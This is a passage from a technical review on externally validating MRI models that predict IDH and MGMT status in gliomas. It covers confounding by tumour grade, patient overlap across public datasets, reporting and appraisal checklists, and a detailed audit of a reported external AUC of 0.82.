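The table shows the four best methods. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed results after sorting patients into ten groups by predicted probability.

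| Method | Mean AUC within a cohort | Calibration error, other untreated cohorts | Calibration error, UCSD-PTGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| BrainDINO | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Pretraining on MRI did not guarantee good performance. BrainIAC and MRI-CORE, both pretrained on MRI, consistently ranked last or nearly last. BiomedCLIP, pretrained on 15 million biomedical images with captions, was the best image model in three of the four cohorts. In the fourth, the Erasmus cohort, BrainDINO narrowly beat it (0.889 to 0.880).

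When the better methods were trained on one untreated cohort and tested on another, their AUC mostly fell by 0.05 to 0.15. The radiomics models trained on Erasmus patients did as well on UCSF-PDGM as they did within the Erasmus cohort, or slightly better. UPENN-GBM was the weakest training cohort, and its within-cohort scores are unreliable because each test set included only 15% of its 16 mutant tumours, or two or three tumours.

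On UCSD-PTGBM, every method's AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.30. The best results were 0.740 for BiomedCLIP trained on UCSF-PDGM and 0.743 for BrainDINO trained on UPENN-GBM. Hollet and colleagues suggest that surgical changes disturb radiomics measurements more than the features learned by image models. However, only about 12 of the 123 patients had the mutation. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.91 for an AUC of 0.74, so the order of the methods could easily change in another group of treated patients.

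TabPFN's low calibration error of 0.07 on those patients is also less impressive than it looks. About 10% of them had a mutation, so giving every patient a 3% chance of one would have produced the same error without telling any patients apart.

### Other tests at new hospitals

One of the strongest earlier tests came from Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. There, van der Voort, Incekara and colleagues (2023), in *Combined molecular subtyping, grading, and segmentation of glioma using multi-task deep learning*, trained one network to outline the tumour and predict its grade, IDH status and 1p/19q status. They trained it on 1,508 patients from 16 institutes, excluding no one for poor scan quality, and tested it on 240 TCGA patients from 13 other institutes. They removed TCGA patients from the BraTS training data and ran the final model on the test set only once.

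The AUC for IDH prediction was 0.90, with an interval of 0.85 to 0.95. The researchers also tried to predict MGMT status early in the project but stopped because the results were poor.

Other models have had similar results:

- *MRI-Based Deep Learning Method for Classification of IDH Mutation Status* (2023), from Yogananda's group, trained a network on the T2 scans of 227 archive patients. Its AUC was 0.86 on more than 1,100 patients from five other sources. The cross-validation error that undermined the group's MGMT result could not inflate a test on separate collections like these.
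- *MRI-based classification of IDH mutation and 1p/19q codeletion status of gliomas* (2023) used age as well as images. Its AUC was 0.87 on patients from Washington University and 0.93 on the Erasmus patients.
- *Two-Stage Training Framework Using Multicontrast MRI Radiomics for IDH Mutation Status Prediction* (2024) reported AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on five outside cohorts after training on 227 patients. These are the highest scores among several models at each site, so they are probably a little optimistic.
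- Farahani, Hejazi and colleagues (2025) built FoundBioNet, which adapts a pretrained segmentation network. Its external AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.91. They report a drop on collections with very few mutant tumours, such as UPENN-GBM. Their abstract names five test collections but gives only four AUCs.

*Diagnostic performance of deep learning for predicting glioma isocitrate dehydrogenase*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found a pooled AUC of 0.93 in internal validation and 0.88 in test cohorts. Performance varied widely, with prediction intervals (the estimated range for a new study) of 62% to 92% for sensitivity and 55% to 96% for specificity.

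*Federated radiomics analysis of preoperative MRI across institutions* reports an AUC of 0.85 for MGMT, almost as good as its 0.88 for IDH. But the 95% intervals it gives are 0.858 to 0.901 for MGMT and 0.810 to 0.860 for IDH. Neither interval contains the corresponding AUC, so at least some of these numbers are wrong.

### Why MRI shows IDH status better

IDH-mutant gliomas often look different from other gliomas, and *Computational Imaging Meets LLMs* lists the main differences. Mutant tumours usually enhance little, have a regular shape and sharp edges, cause less swelling and tend to lie in the frontal lobe. Tumours without the mutation more often enhance strongly, contain dead tissue, have irregular edges and cross the midline of the brain. MGMT methylation has no comparably reliable set of visible signs.

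The most specific sign is the T2-FLAIR mismatch, in which the tumour is bright on T2 but mostly dark on FLAIR, except for a bright rim. It points to an IDH-mutant tumour without 1p/19q codeletion, but many mutant tumours don't show it. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) developed an automatic measure of the mismatch and studied it in 218 patients with lower-grade gliomas (*Deep learning-based quantification of T2-FLAIR mismatch sign*).

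Turning such a sign into a computer measurement doesn't always help. In *Computational Imaging Meets LLMs*, the language model GPT-5 predicted each tumour's IDH type from measurements of the tumour. Without the mismatch measurements, it correctly classified more of the mutant astrocytomas (92% instead of 84%) but fewer of the glioblastomas (69% instead of 87%).

### When grade gives away the answer

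Little enhancement and regular edges are also signs of a low-grade tumour. In *A Tumour-Aware Multimodal Framework for Explainable Prediction of IDH Mutation in Gliomas* (2026), about 84% of grade 2 and 66% of grade 3 tumours have an IDH mutation, but only a small share of grade 4 tumours do.

On van der Voort and colleagues' test set, a model could score almost as well as their network by recognising grade alone. Among tumours with known IDH status and grade, 83 of the 88 IDH-mutant tumours were grade 2 or 3, and 106 of the 128 IDH-wildtype tumours were grade 4. Calling every grade 2 or 3 tumour mutant would give an AUC of 0.89, compared with the network's 0.90.

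Within grades 2 and 3, the network's IDH AUC was 0.81 (interval 0.72 to 0.89). The network therefore seems to have used more than the difference between lower-grade and grade 4 tumours, although grade 2 and grade 3 tumours also differ from each other. Within grade 4, the AUC was 0.64 (interval 0.21 to 0.99), but only five tumours were mutant.

Patient selection can make the problem worse. In *Computational Imaging Meets LLMs*, all 295 mutant tumours were grade 2 or 3 and all 1,132 others were grade 4, so GPT-5 could have reached its overall accuracy of 92% by recognising the grade rather than the mutation.

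*IDH Mutation Assessment in Gliomas from Anatomical MRI Using Deep Learning* (Bas and Ozturk-Isik, 2026) reported an AUC of 0.971 on 59 internal test patients from UCSF-PDGM. The study excluded 24 astrocytomas labelled as lacking the mutation because the data didn't include enough genetic information to classify them under the 2021 rules. This exclusion makes diagnostic sense, but it removed patients who could have shown whether the model was relying on grade. The model also received each patient's age and sex, so the AUC doesn't measure the contribution of the images alone.

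Heat maps of what a network attends to can't show whether it recognises IDH status or tumour grade. In Christodoulou and colleagues' study, the heat maps highlight enhancement in a tumour without the IDH mutation, but a model that recognises either one would be expected to highlight that area.

### Why a one-sided cohort can't settle it

Testing only on glioblastomas removes most differences in grade, but usually leaves too few IDH-mutant tumours. In the IvyGAP patients used in *Computational Imaging Meets LLMs*, only one of 31 tumours was mutant. GPT-5 missed it and was right for 94% of the patients, while calling every tumour non-mutant would have been right for 97%.

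UPENN-GBM is about as imbalanced, with mutations in 3% of the tumours tested, so mislabelling even a few tumours could change the result. According to Bakas, Sako and colleagues (2022) in *The University of Pennsylvania glioblastoma (UPenn-GBM) cohort*, the hospital tested for mutations with gene sequencing, a tissue stain or both. The stain detects only one mutation, IDH1-R132H, so some tumours with rarer mutations may count as non-mutant.

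The most informative patients are those who break the usual pattern, with either a grade 4 tumour that has the IDH mutation or a lower-grade tumour that doesn't. UCSF-PDGM has only about 50 such patients out of 501. A tester should count them before choosing a cohort, because even a large cohort can include very few.

### Comparing a model with age and grade

A fair test asks how much the images add to what age and grade already reveal:

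1. Fit a simple model to the training patients using only age and grade.
2. Fit a second model that also uses the imaging model's score. The training patients' scores must come from cross-validation, because a network's scores for patients it has trained on are unrealistically good.
3. Run both models unchanged on the same new patients, and report the difference in AUC with a paired confidence interval.
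4. Report the imaging model's AUC within each grade.

When tumour grade is used as a baseline for IDH prediction, it should be the grade assigned from the tumour's appearance under the microscope, before genetic testing. The final grade can already reflect IDH status, because the 2021 classification takes it into account. Doctors don't know the grade before surgery, so a test of whether a model would help them at that point should instead use a baseline of age and what a radiologist can see.

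Zheng, Zhang and colleagues made both kinds of comparison in *Explainable volumetric deep learning from contrast-enhanced T1-weighted MRI for preoperative IDH prediction* (2026), though none used age and grade alone. They trained networks on T1c scans from one hospital in Chongqing and tested them on 65 other patients from that hospital and 138 from a second one. Their clinical baseline combined age with five features that radiologists scored by eye, including enhancement and location. The table gives the AUCs.

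| Patients | Predictor | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Imaging model | 0.795 | 0.929 |
| All | Age and visible features | 0.793 (cross-validation) | 0.782 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | Imaging model | 0.713 | 0.887 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | Grade alone | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | Grade and imaging | 0.793 | 0.968 |
| Grade 4 only | Imaging model | 0.457 | 0.900 |

At the second hospital, imaging outperformed the clinical baseline and raised the AUC for grades 3 and 4 by 0.127 (interval 0.046 to 0.213). At the first hospital, adding imaging to grade did not improve prediction. The grade 4 results also conflict, but they depend on eight IDH-mutant tumours at one hospital and seven at the other.

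The results from the second hospital are probably too favourable, because Zheng and colleagues tried six classifiers with each network and reported the one with the highest AUC on that hospital's patients. They acknowledge that those patients can't independently confirm the chosen model.

The clinical baseline also looks too weak. At the second hospital, the mean age was 43 for patients with the IDH mutation and 58 for the others. If ages are normally distributed in each group, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.85, well above the 0.782 for age combined with visible features. Grade alone would give 0.95 for all 138 patients, higher than the imaging model's AUC. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers had regraded the tumours under the 2021 rules and every tumour without the mutation was grade 4.

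Older studies disagree on whether adding age to imaging improves prediction. *Multiregional radiomics profiling from multiparametric MRI* (2018) found that a model for glioblastomas did better with age and imaging together than with imaging or clinical factors alone. In *Qualitative and Quantitative MRI Analysis in IDH1 Genotype Prediction of Lower-Grade Gliomas* (2021), adding age and sex to the imaging model lowered the AUC from 0.879 to 0.859. Age may add little there because lower-grade tumours mostly affect younger adults, or because the images already reflect age.

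Researchers could make a better comparison without collecting new scans, because van der Voort and colleagues published their network's prediction for every test patient, and the ages of nearly all these patients are public. Within grade 2 and grade 3 tumours separately, researchers could compare predictions from age alone with predictions from age plus the network's score. This would show how much of the AUC of 0.81 comes from something other than age and grade.

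## Reporting a validation and judging a published one

Readers can check a published validation only if its authors report how they processed the scans, who the test patients were and what the model predicted. Three sets of guidelines cover most of this, but none deals properly with a problem peculiar to public glioma data, which is that the same patient can be in several collections.

### What the reporting and appraisal tools cover

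The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that every paper on a clinical prediction model should report. It suits MGMT and IDH models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a marker. The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) gives 44 items for imaging AI in general, so it also suits segmentation. CLAIM discourages the word "validation" as ambiguous and favors "external testing" for tests on data from another institution.

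*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging studies, not for reporting them. An assessor answers 16 questions about the model's development and 18 about its testing, or only the 18 if the study tests an existing model. The assessor then rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear, and separately rates whether the patients, inputs and outcome match the intended use.

The table shows which items or questions in each tool bear on external data.

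| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM 2024 | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the test data | 5a | 7 | 1.1 |
| Treatment, and differences from the training data | 6c, 16, 20c | 19, 36 | Applicability ratings |
| How people or laboratories made the reference labels | 8a–8c | 14–18 | 3.1–3.3 |
| Sample size | 10 | 21 | 4.2 |
| Confidence intervals or other measures of uncertainty | 23a | 29, 37, 38 | None |
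| Whether test patients were also in the training data | Glossary only | 20, in part | 4.5, only if the developer split the data |

PROBAST+AI has no question about confidence intervals because Moons and colleagues treat bias and imprecision as different problems. A test on 30 patients can be unbiased and still too imprecise to use, so readers need the confidence interval as well as the PROBAST+AI rating.

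Moons and colleagues, who developed the tool, suggest that regulators use it when reviewing software submitted as a medical device, and they name the US Food and Drug Administration among its possible users. A low risk of bias doesn't show that a model meets US or EU rules.

### What the tools miss in public glioma data

Collins and colleagues state in their glossary that no participant should be in both the training and evaluation data. But none of the 52 sub-items in their checklist covers how authors ensured this.

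Item 20 of CLAIM covers the level at which data partitions are separate, such as patients or images. BraTS 2021 and UCSF-PDGM share patients but not IDs, so someone who trains on the first and tests on the second could answer "patients" in good faith. In PROBAST+AI, the data leakage question applies only if the developer split one dataset into training and test sets. When the test set is a separately named collection, an assessor can answer "not applicable" and never discover the overlap.

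Authors should include a short statement about overlap between the training and test patients. For a BraTS 2021 model tested on UCSF-PDGM, it might say that they matched all 501 patients using the hospital's metadata, found 299 in the BraTS data, removed them and tested on the other 202. Authors should also say whether the test hospital also supplied training scans, whether the tumor outlines came from the BraTS annotation process, and which possible overlaps they could not check.

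Brak and colleagues also recommend that authors state which level of validation they performed and how far performance fell from the internal result, and that they identify each dataset by a permanent identifier such as a DOI. Of the 213 studies in their review, 16 did not say which dataset they used.

Glioma research has a poor record on reporting. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored 138 studies from 2018 to 2021 against the original CLAIM checklist. The studies averaged 20 out of 42, with weaknesses in how they described data, reference labels and validation. *Systematic Literature Review of Machine Learning Algorithms Using Pretherapy Radiologic Imaging* (Lost, Verma and colleagues, 2023) used the previous version of PROBAST to assess 85 studies that predicted genetic markers in gliomas, and rated all of them at high risk of bias.

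Only 18 of the 95 models in those studies had an external test. Three of the 18 predicted MGMT status, with an average external AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for internal tests. Later tests on patients known to be new to the model have mostly given AUCs below 0.65, so the word "external" in a paper is weak evidence on its own.

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) describes a scoring system for the newer checklist. The scores measure how complete a report is, but a complete report can still be wrong. For example, the code for the 2021 MGMT study mixed training and test patients.

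### What a dataset release should contain

Recording these details when releasing a dataset is much easier than reconstructing them years later. The table lists what others need to validate a model on the data.

| What to release | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Permanent patient IDs, with a table linking them to earlier releases | Remove patients the model has already seen |
| A DOI and version number | Show exactly which patients and labels they used |
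| Scanner make, field strength, slice thickness and timing settings | Compare results between scanners |
| A code for each hospital | Score each hospital separately |
| Preprocessing code, software versions and the transformation matrix for each scan | Repeat the processing and move outlines back to the original scan |
| Outlines by a second annotator, drawn from scratch, for a random sample | Compare the model's errors with human disagreement |
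| The MGMT test, its cut-off and the measured percentage | Apply another cut-off or leave out borderline tumours |
| Treatment before each scan, and the time between the scan and the tissue sample | Separate untreated from treated patients and spot old labels |

BraTS 2021 lacks several of these items, partly for privacy reasons. Tejani and colleagues ask authors to explain how they removed protected health information to comply with laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the EU. But some items in the table, such as field strength and slice thickness, reveal almost nothing about a patient. Exact scan dates are riskier, but a hospital can replace them with the number of days since diagnosis. It can also round the MGMT percentage to a whole number, because an unusually precise value could help someone match a patient to another record.

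Linked IDs are the hardest case because they may reveal who a patient is, for example when one collection gives age and survival and another gives rare mutations. Where that risk is too high, the hospital or archive could keep the linking table private and check for overlap itself. A tester would send it a list of training IDs and get back a list of test patients to remove.

A hospital that contributes to several collections could also give each patient the same code in all of them, calculated from the medical record number with a secret key. Without the key, anyone who knew the method could try all ten million possible seven-digit record numbers. A shared code still links the patient's records, so it doesn't remove the risk from combining them.

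### What hidden test sets and prospective studies add

With a hidden test set, developers can't train on the test patients or look at their labels. They can still learn from the scores if they can submit more than once, so the final test should allow only one attempt. When a thousand teams enter, the winner's score is partly luck, so the organisers should confirm it on a second hidden group of patients.

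A hidden test set can also include patients whose scans are publicly available. Some UCSF-PDGM patients may be in the hidden BraTS 2021 test set, so a team that trained on all of UCSF-PDGM and then entered BraTS could be scored partly on its own training patients. Organisers should ask entrants to list every dataset they used, then check those datasets for patients in the test set.

Keeping labels hidden also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors, so the organisers have to do it, as one of them did for part of the FeTS data.

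In a prospective study, a hospital fixes the model and the analysis plan before running the model on new patients as they arrive. Tejani and colleagues recommend this where possible. Patients diagnosed after the developers finished the model can't be in its training data under any ID. The study can also include patients with missing sequences, poor scans or failed processing, whom public datasets often leave out. For MGMT and IDH, the laboratory result comes after the scan, so nobody can choose patients by their result.

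The main drawback is the time it takes to collect enough patients. Distinguishing an AUC of 0.60 from guessing takes about 130 patients with methylated tumours and 130 without. A hospital with 100 new glioblastoma patients a year, half of them methylated, would need more than two and a half years. Even a good result shows only that the model is accurate. To find out whether it improves treatment, researchers have to compare what happens to patients with and without it. Collins and colleagues point to separate guidelines for those studies, DECIDE-AI for early clinical use and CONSORT-AI for trials.

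### A worked audit: an external AUC of 0.82 for MGMT

*Explainable Deep Radiogenomic Molecular Imaging for MGMT Methylation Prediction in Glioblastoma* (Jamil, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.82 on external patients. The paper is dated February 2025 but came out in January 2026. Its model combines radiomics with a neural network that uses all four MRI sequences. If the result is right, it is far better than earlier results on new patients, so it deserves a close look.

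Jamil is inconsistent about which patients formed the external set. In the abstract, Jamil gives RSNA-MICCAI as the training data and BraTS 2021 as the external data. These collections contain the same patients, so that test would not be external. In the methods and results, the external set is UCSD-PTGBM, with 109 patients, 54 with methylated tumours and 55 without. The abstract is probably wrong, because the methods describe in detail how Jamil prepared the UCSD-PTGBM data. The Cancer Imaging Archive does not list UCSD-PTGBM as a source of BraTS 2021, so there is no known overlap, although Jamil does not report checking for any.

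Jamil counts 1,470 training patients with tumour outlines. This equals the 1,251 BraTS training cases plus the 219 validation cases, but the organisers withhold the validation outlines. Jamil also counts 672 patients with MGMT labels, 87 more than the 585 in the labelled RSNA-MICCAI data. The paper doesn't explain where the extra outlines and labels came from. It gives 663 patients for the MGMT model but only 577 for radiomics, which the combined model needs for every patient.

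Jamil's methods describe a single 80/20 split, but the results come from five-fold cross-validation. These may be the same experiment, since each fold also trains on 80% of the patients. But five folds produce five models, and Jamil does not say which of them made the external predictions, or whether their predictions were averaged. The methods also name two boosted-tree programs for the final classifier, XGBoost and CatBoost, and Jamil does not say which one produced the results.

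One part of the methods uses the outlines supplied with UCSD-PTGBM, and another has the model generate them. This matters because the outline determines the radiomics measurements and how the program crops the scan. Jamil's program treats label 4 as enhancing tumour, as in BraTS 2021, but in the newer BraTS codes label 4 is the surgical cavity. If the supplied outlines follow the newer codes, the program would measure the cavity as tumour.

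**Stage of disease**

The training scans all came before surgery, but most UCSD-PTGBM patients had already had tumour removed, and the rest had undergone biopsy. Hollet and colleagues used each patient's earliest available scan. Jamil does not say which scan the model received, and attributes the differences between the datasets to scan protocols and demographics without discussing treatment.

Nearly all the external patients had already had surgery or a biopsy, so the test does not measure how well the model works before either procedure. This weakens the paper's main clinical claim, that the model could spare patients a biopsy. Anyone using PROBAST+AI to judge the model for use before surgery should rate concern about applicability as high.

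The 0.82 could overstate how well the model would perform on scans taken before treatment, even if treated tumours are harder to read. Methylated tumours respond better to temozolomide, so scans taken after chemotherapy might show less remaining tumour. A model could pick up that response, which scans taken before treatment can't show.

**How precise is the result?** The external results have no confidence intervals, but readers can calculate them from the patient counts with Hanley and McNeil's formula.

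| Model | Internal AUC | External AUC | Calculated 95% interval, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiomics only | 0.837 | Not given | – |
| Neural network only | 0.663 | 0.73 | 0.64–0.82 |
| Both combined | 0.871 | 0.82 | 0.74–0.90 |

Even the lower end of the combined model's interval is well above 0.63, so the small sample can't explain the high score. Either the model uses a signal that others don't, or something in the data or procedure has raised its score.

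The network alone unexpectedly scored higher on treated patients at a new hospital (0.73) than on patients like those it was trained on (0.663), but the interval includes 0.663, so the difference could be due to chance. More surprisingly, radiomics alone reached 0.837 internally, while other groups using radiomics on public glioma collections have mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Radiomics seems to provide most of the combined model's performance, so the missing external score for radiomics alone is the most important gap in the table.

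**Are the numbers possible?** Two of the internal results can't be right as labelled. Jamil reports a macro-F1 of 0.818 with an accuracy of 0.803 for radiomics, and 0.686 with 0.644 for the network. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, and with only two classes it can't exceed accuracy. If a model makes E errors in total and gets T patients right in one class, the F1 for that class is 2T / (2T + E). For a given total of correct answers, the average of the two F1 scores is highest when T is the same in both classes, and it then equals the accuracy. The most likely explanation is a harmless labelling error, with ordinary F1 scores for methylated tumours reported as macro-F1.

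Jamil also announces results on calibration and on different ways of combining the two parts of the model, but the paper contains neither.

The study does several things well. Jamil tested on a separate collection with nearly equal classes and gave the number in each, which made it possible to calculate the intervals. According to the methods section, the models and decision threshold stayed fixed, nothing was fine-tuned on the San Diego patients, and the radiomics scaling came from the training data alone. The study also usefully reports the network's weaker score next to the combined one.

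Most of the open questions would take little new work to answer. Jamil could publish the code and, for each of the 109 patients, the ID, the scan used, the label and the predicted probability. Others could then recalculate the AUC, check calibration and compare patients by type of surgery. Running radiomics alone on the same patients, first with the supplied outlines and then with generated ones, would show where the performance comes from. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled training labels would help reveal any leak.

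The decisive test would use untreated patients from a hospital that gave no scans to BraTS. Fifty patients in each class would be enough to give a model whose true AUC is 0.82 a better than 90% chance of scoring significantly above 0.63. Until someone runs this test, the result is promising but shouldn't outweigh the larger studies that found little or no signal.

### Checklist

Testers can use this list to plan a validation, and readers can use it to judge one.

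1. Name every dataset used to build or test the model, with its version, including any pretraining data.
2. Match the test patients to the training patients, remove all shared ones, and report how many there were.
3. Process the scans as the developers did, and check the label codes before and after.
4. State who drew the outlines, or which laboratory test and cut-off gave the marker status. Leave out unknown results.
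5. Compare treatment, grade, scanners and marker frequency with the training data.
6. Calculate the expected precision. Fix the main measure, the threshold, the subgroups and the rule for absent regions.
7. Keep any patients used to correct the model out of the test.
8. Run the final model once, and count every exclusion and failure.
9. Report intervals, results for each hospital and the worst cases. For marker prediction, add calibration and a comparison with age and grade.
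10. Publish the code and each patient's prediction, as far as privacy allows, and make sure the abstract, methods and tables agree.
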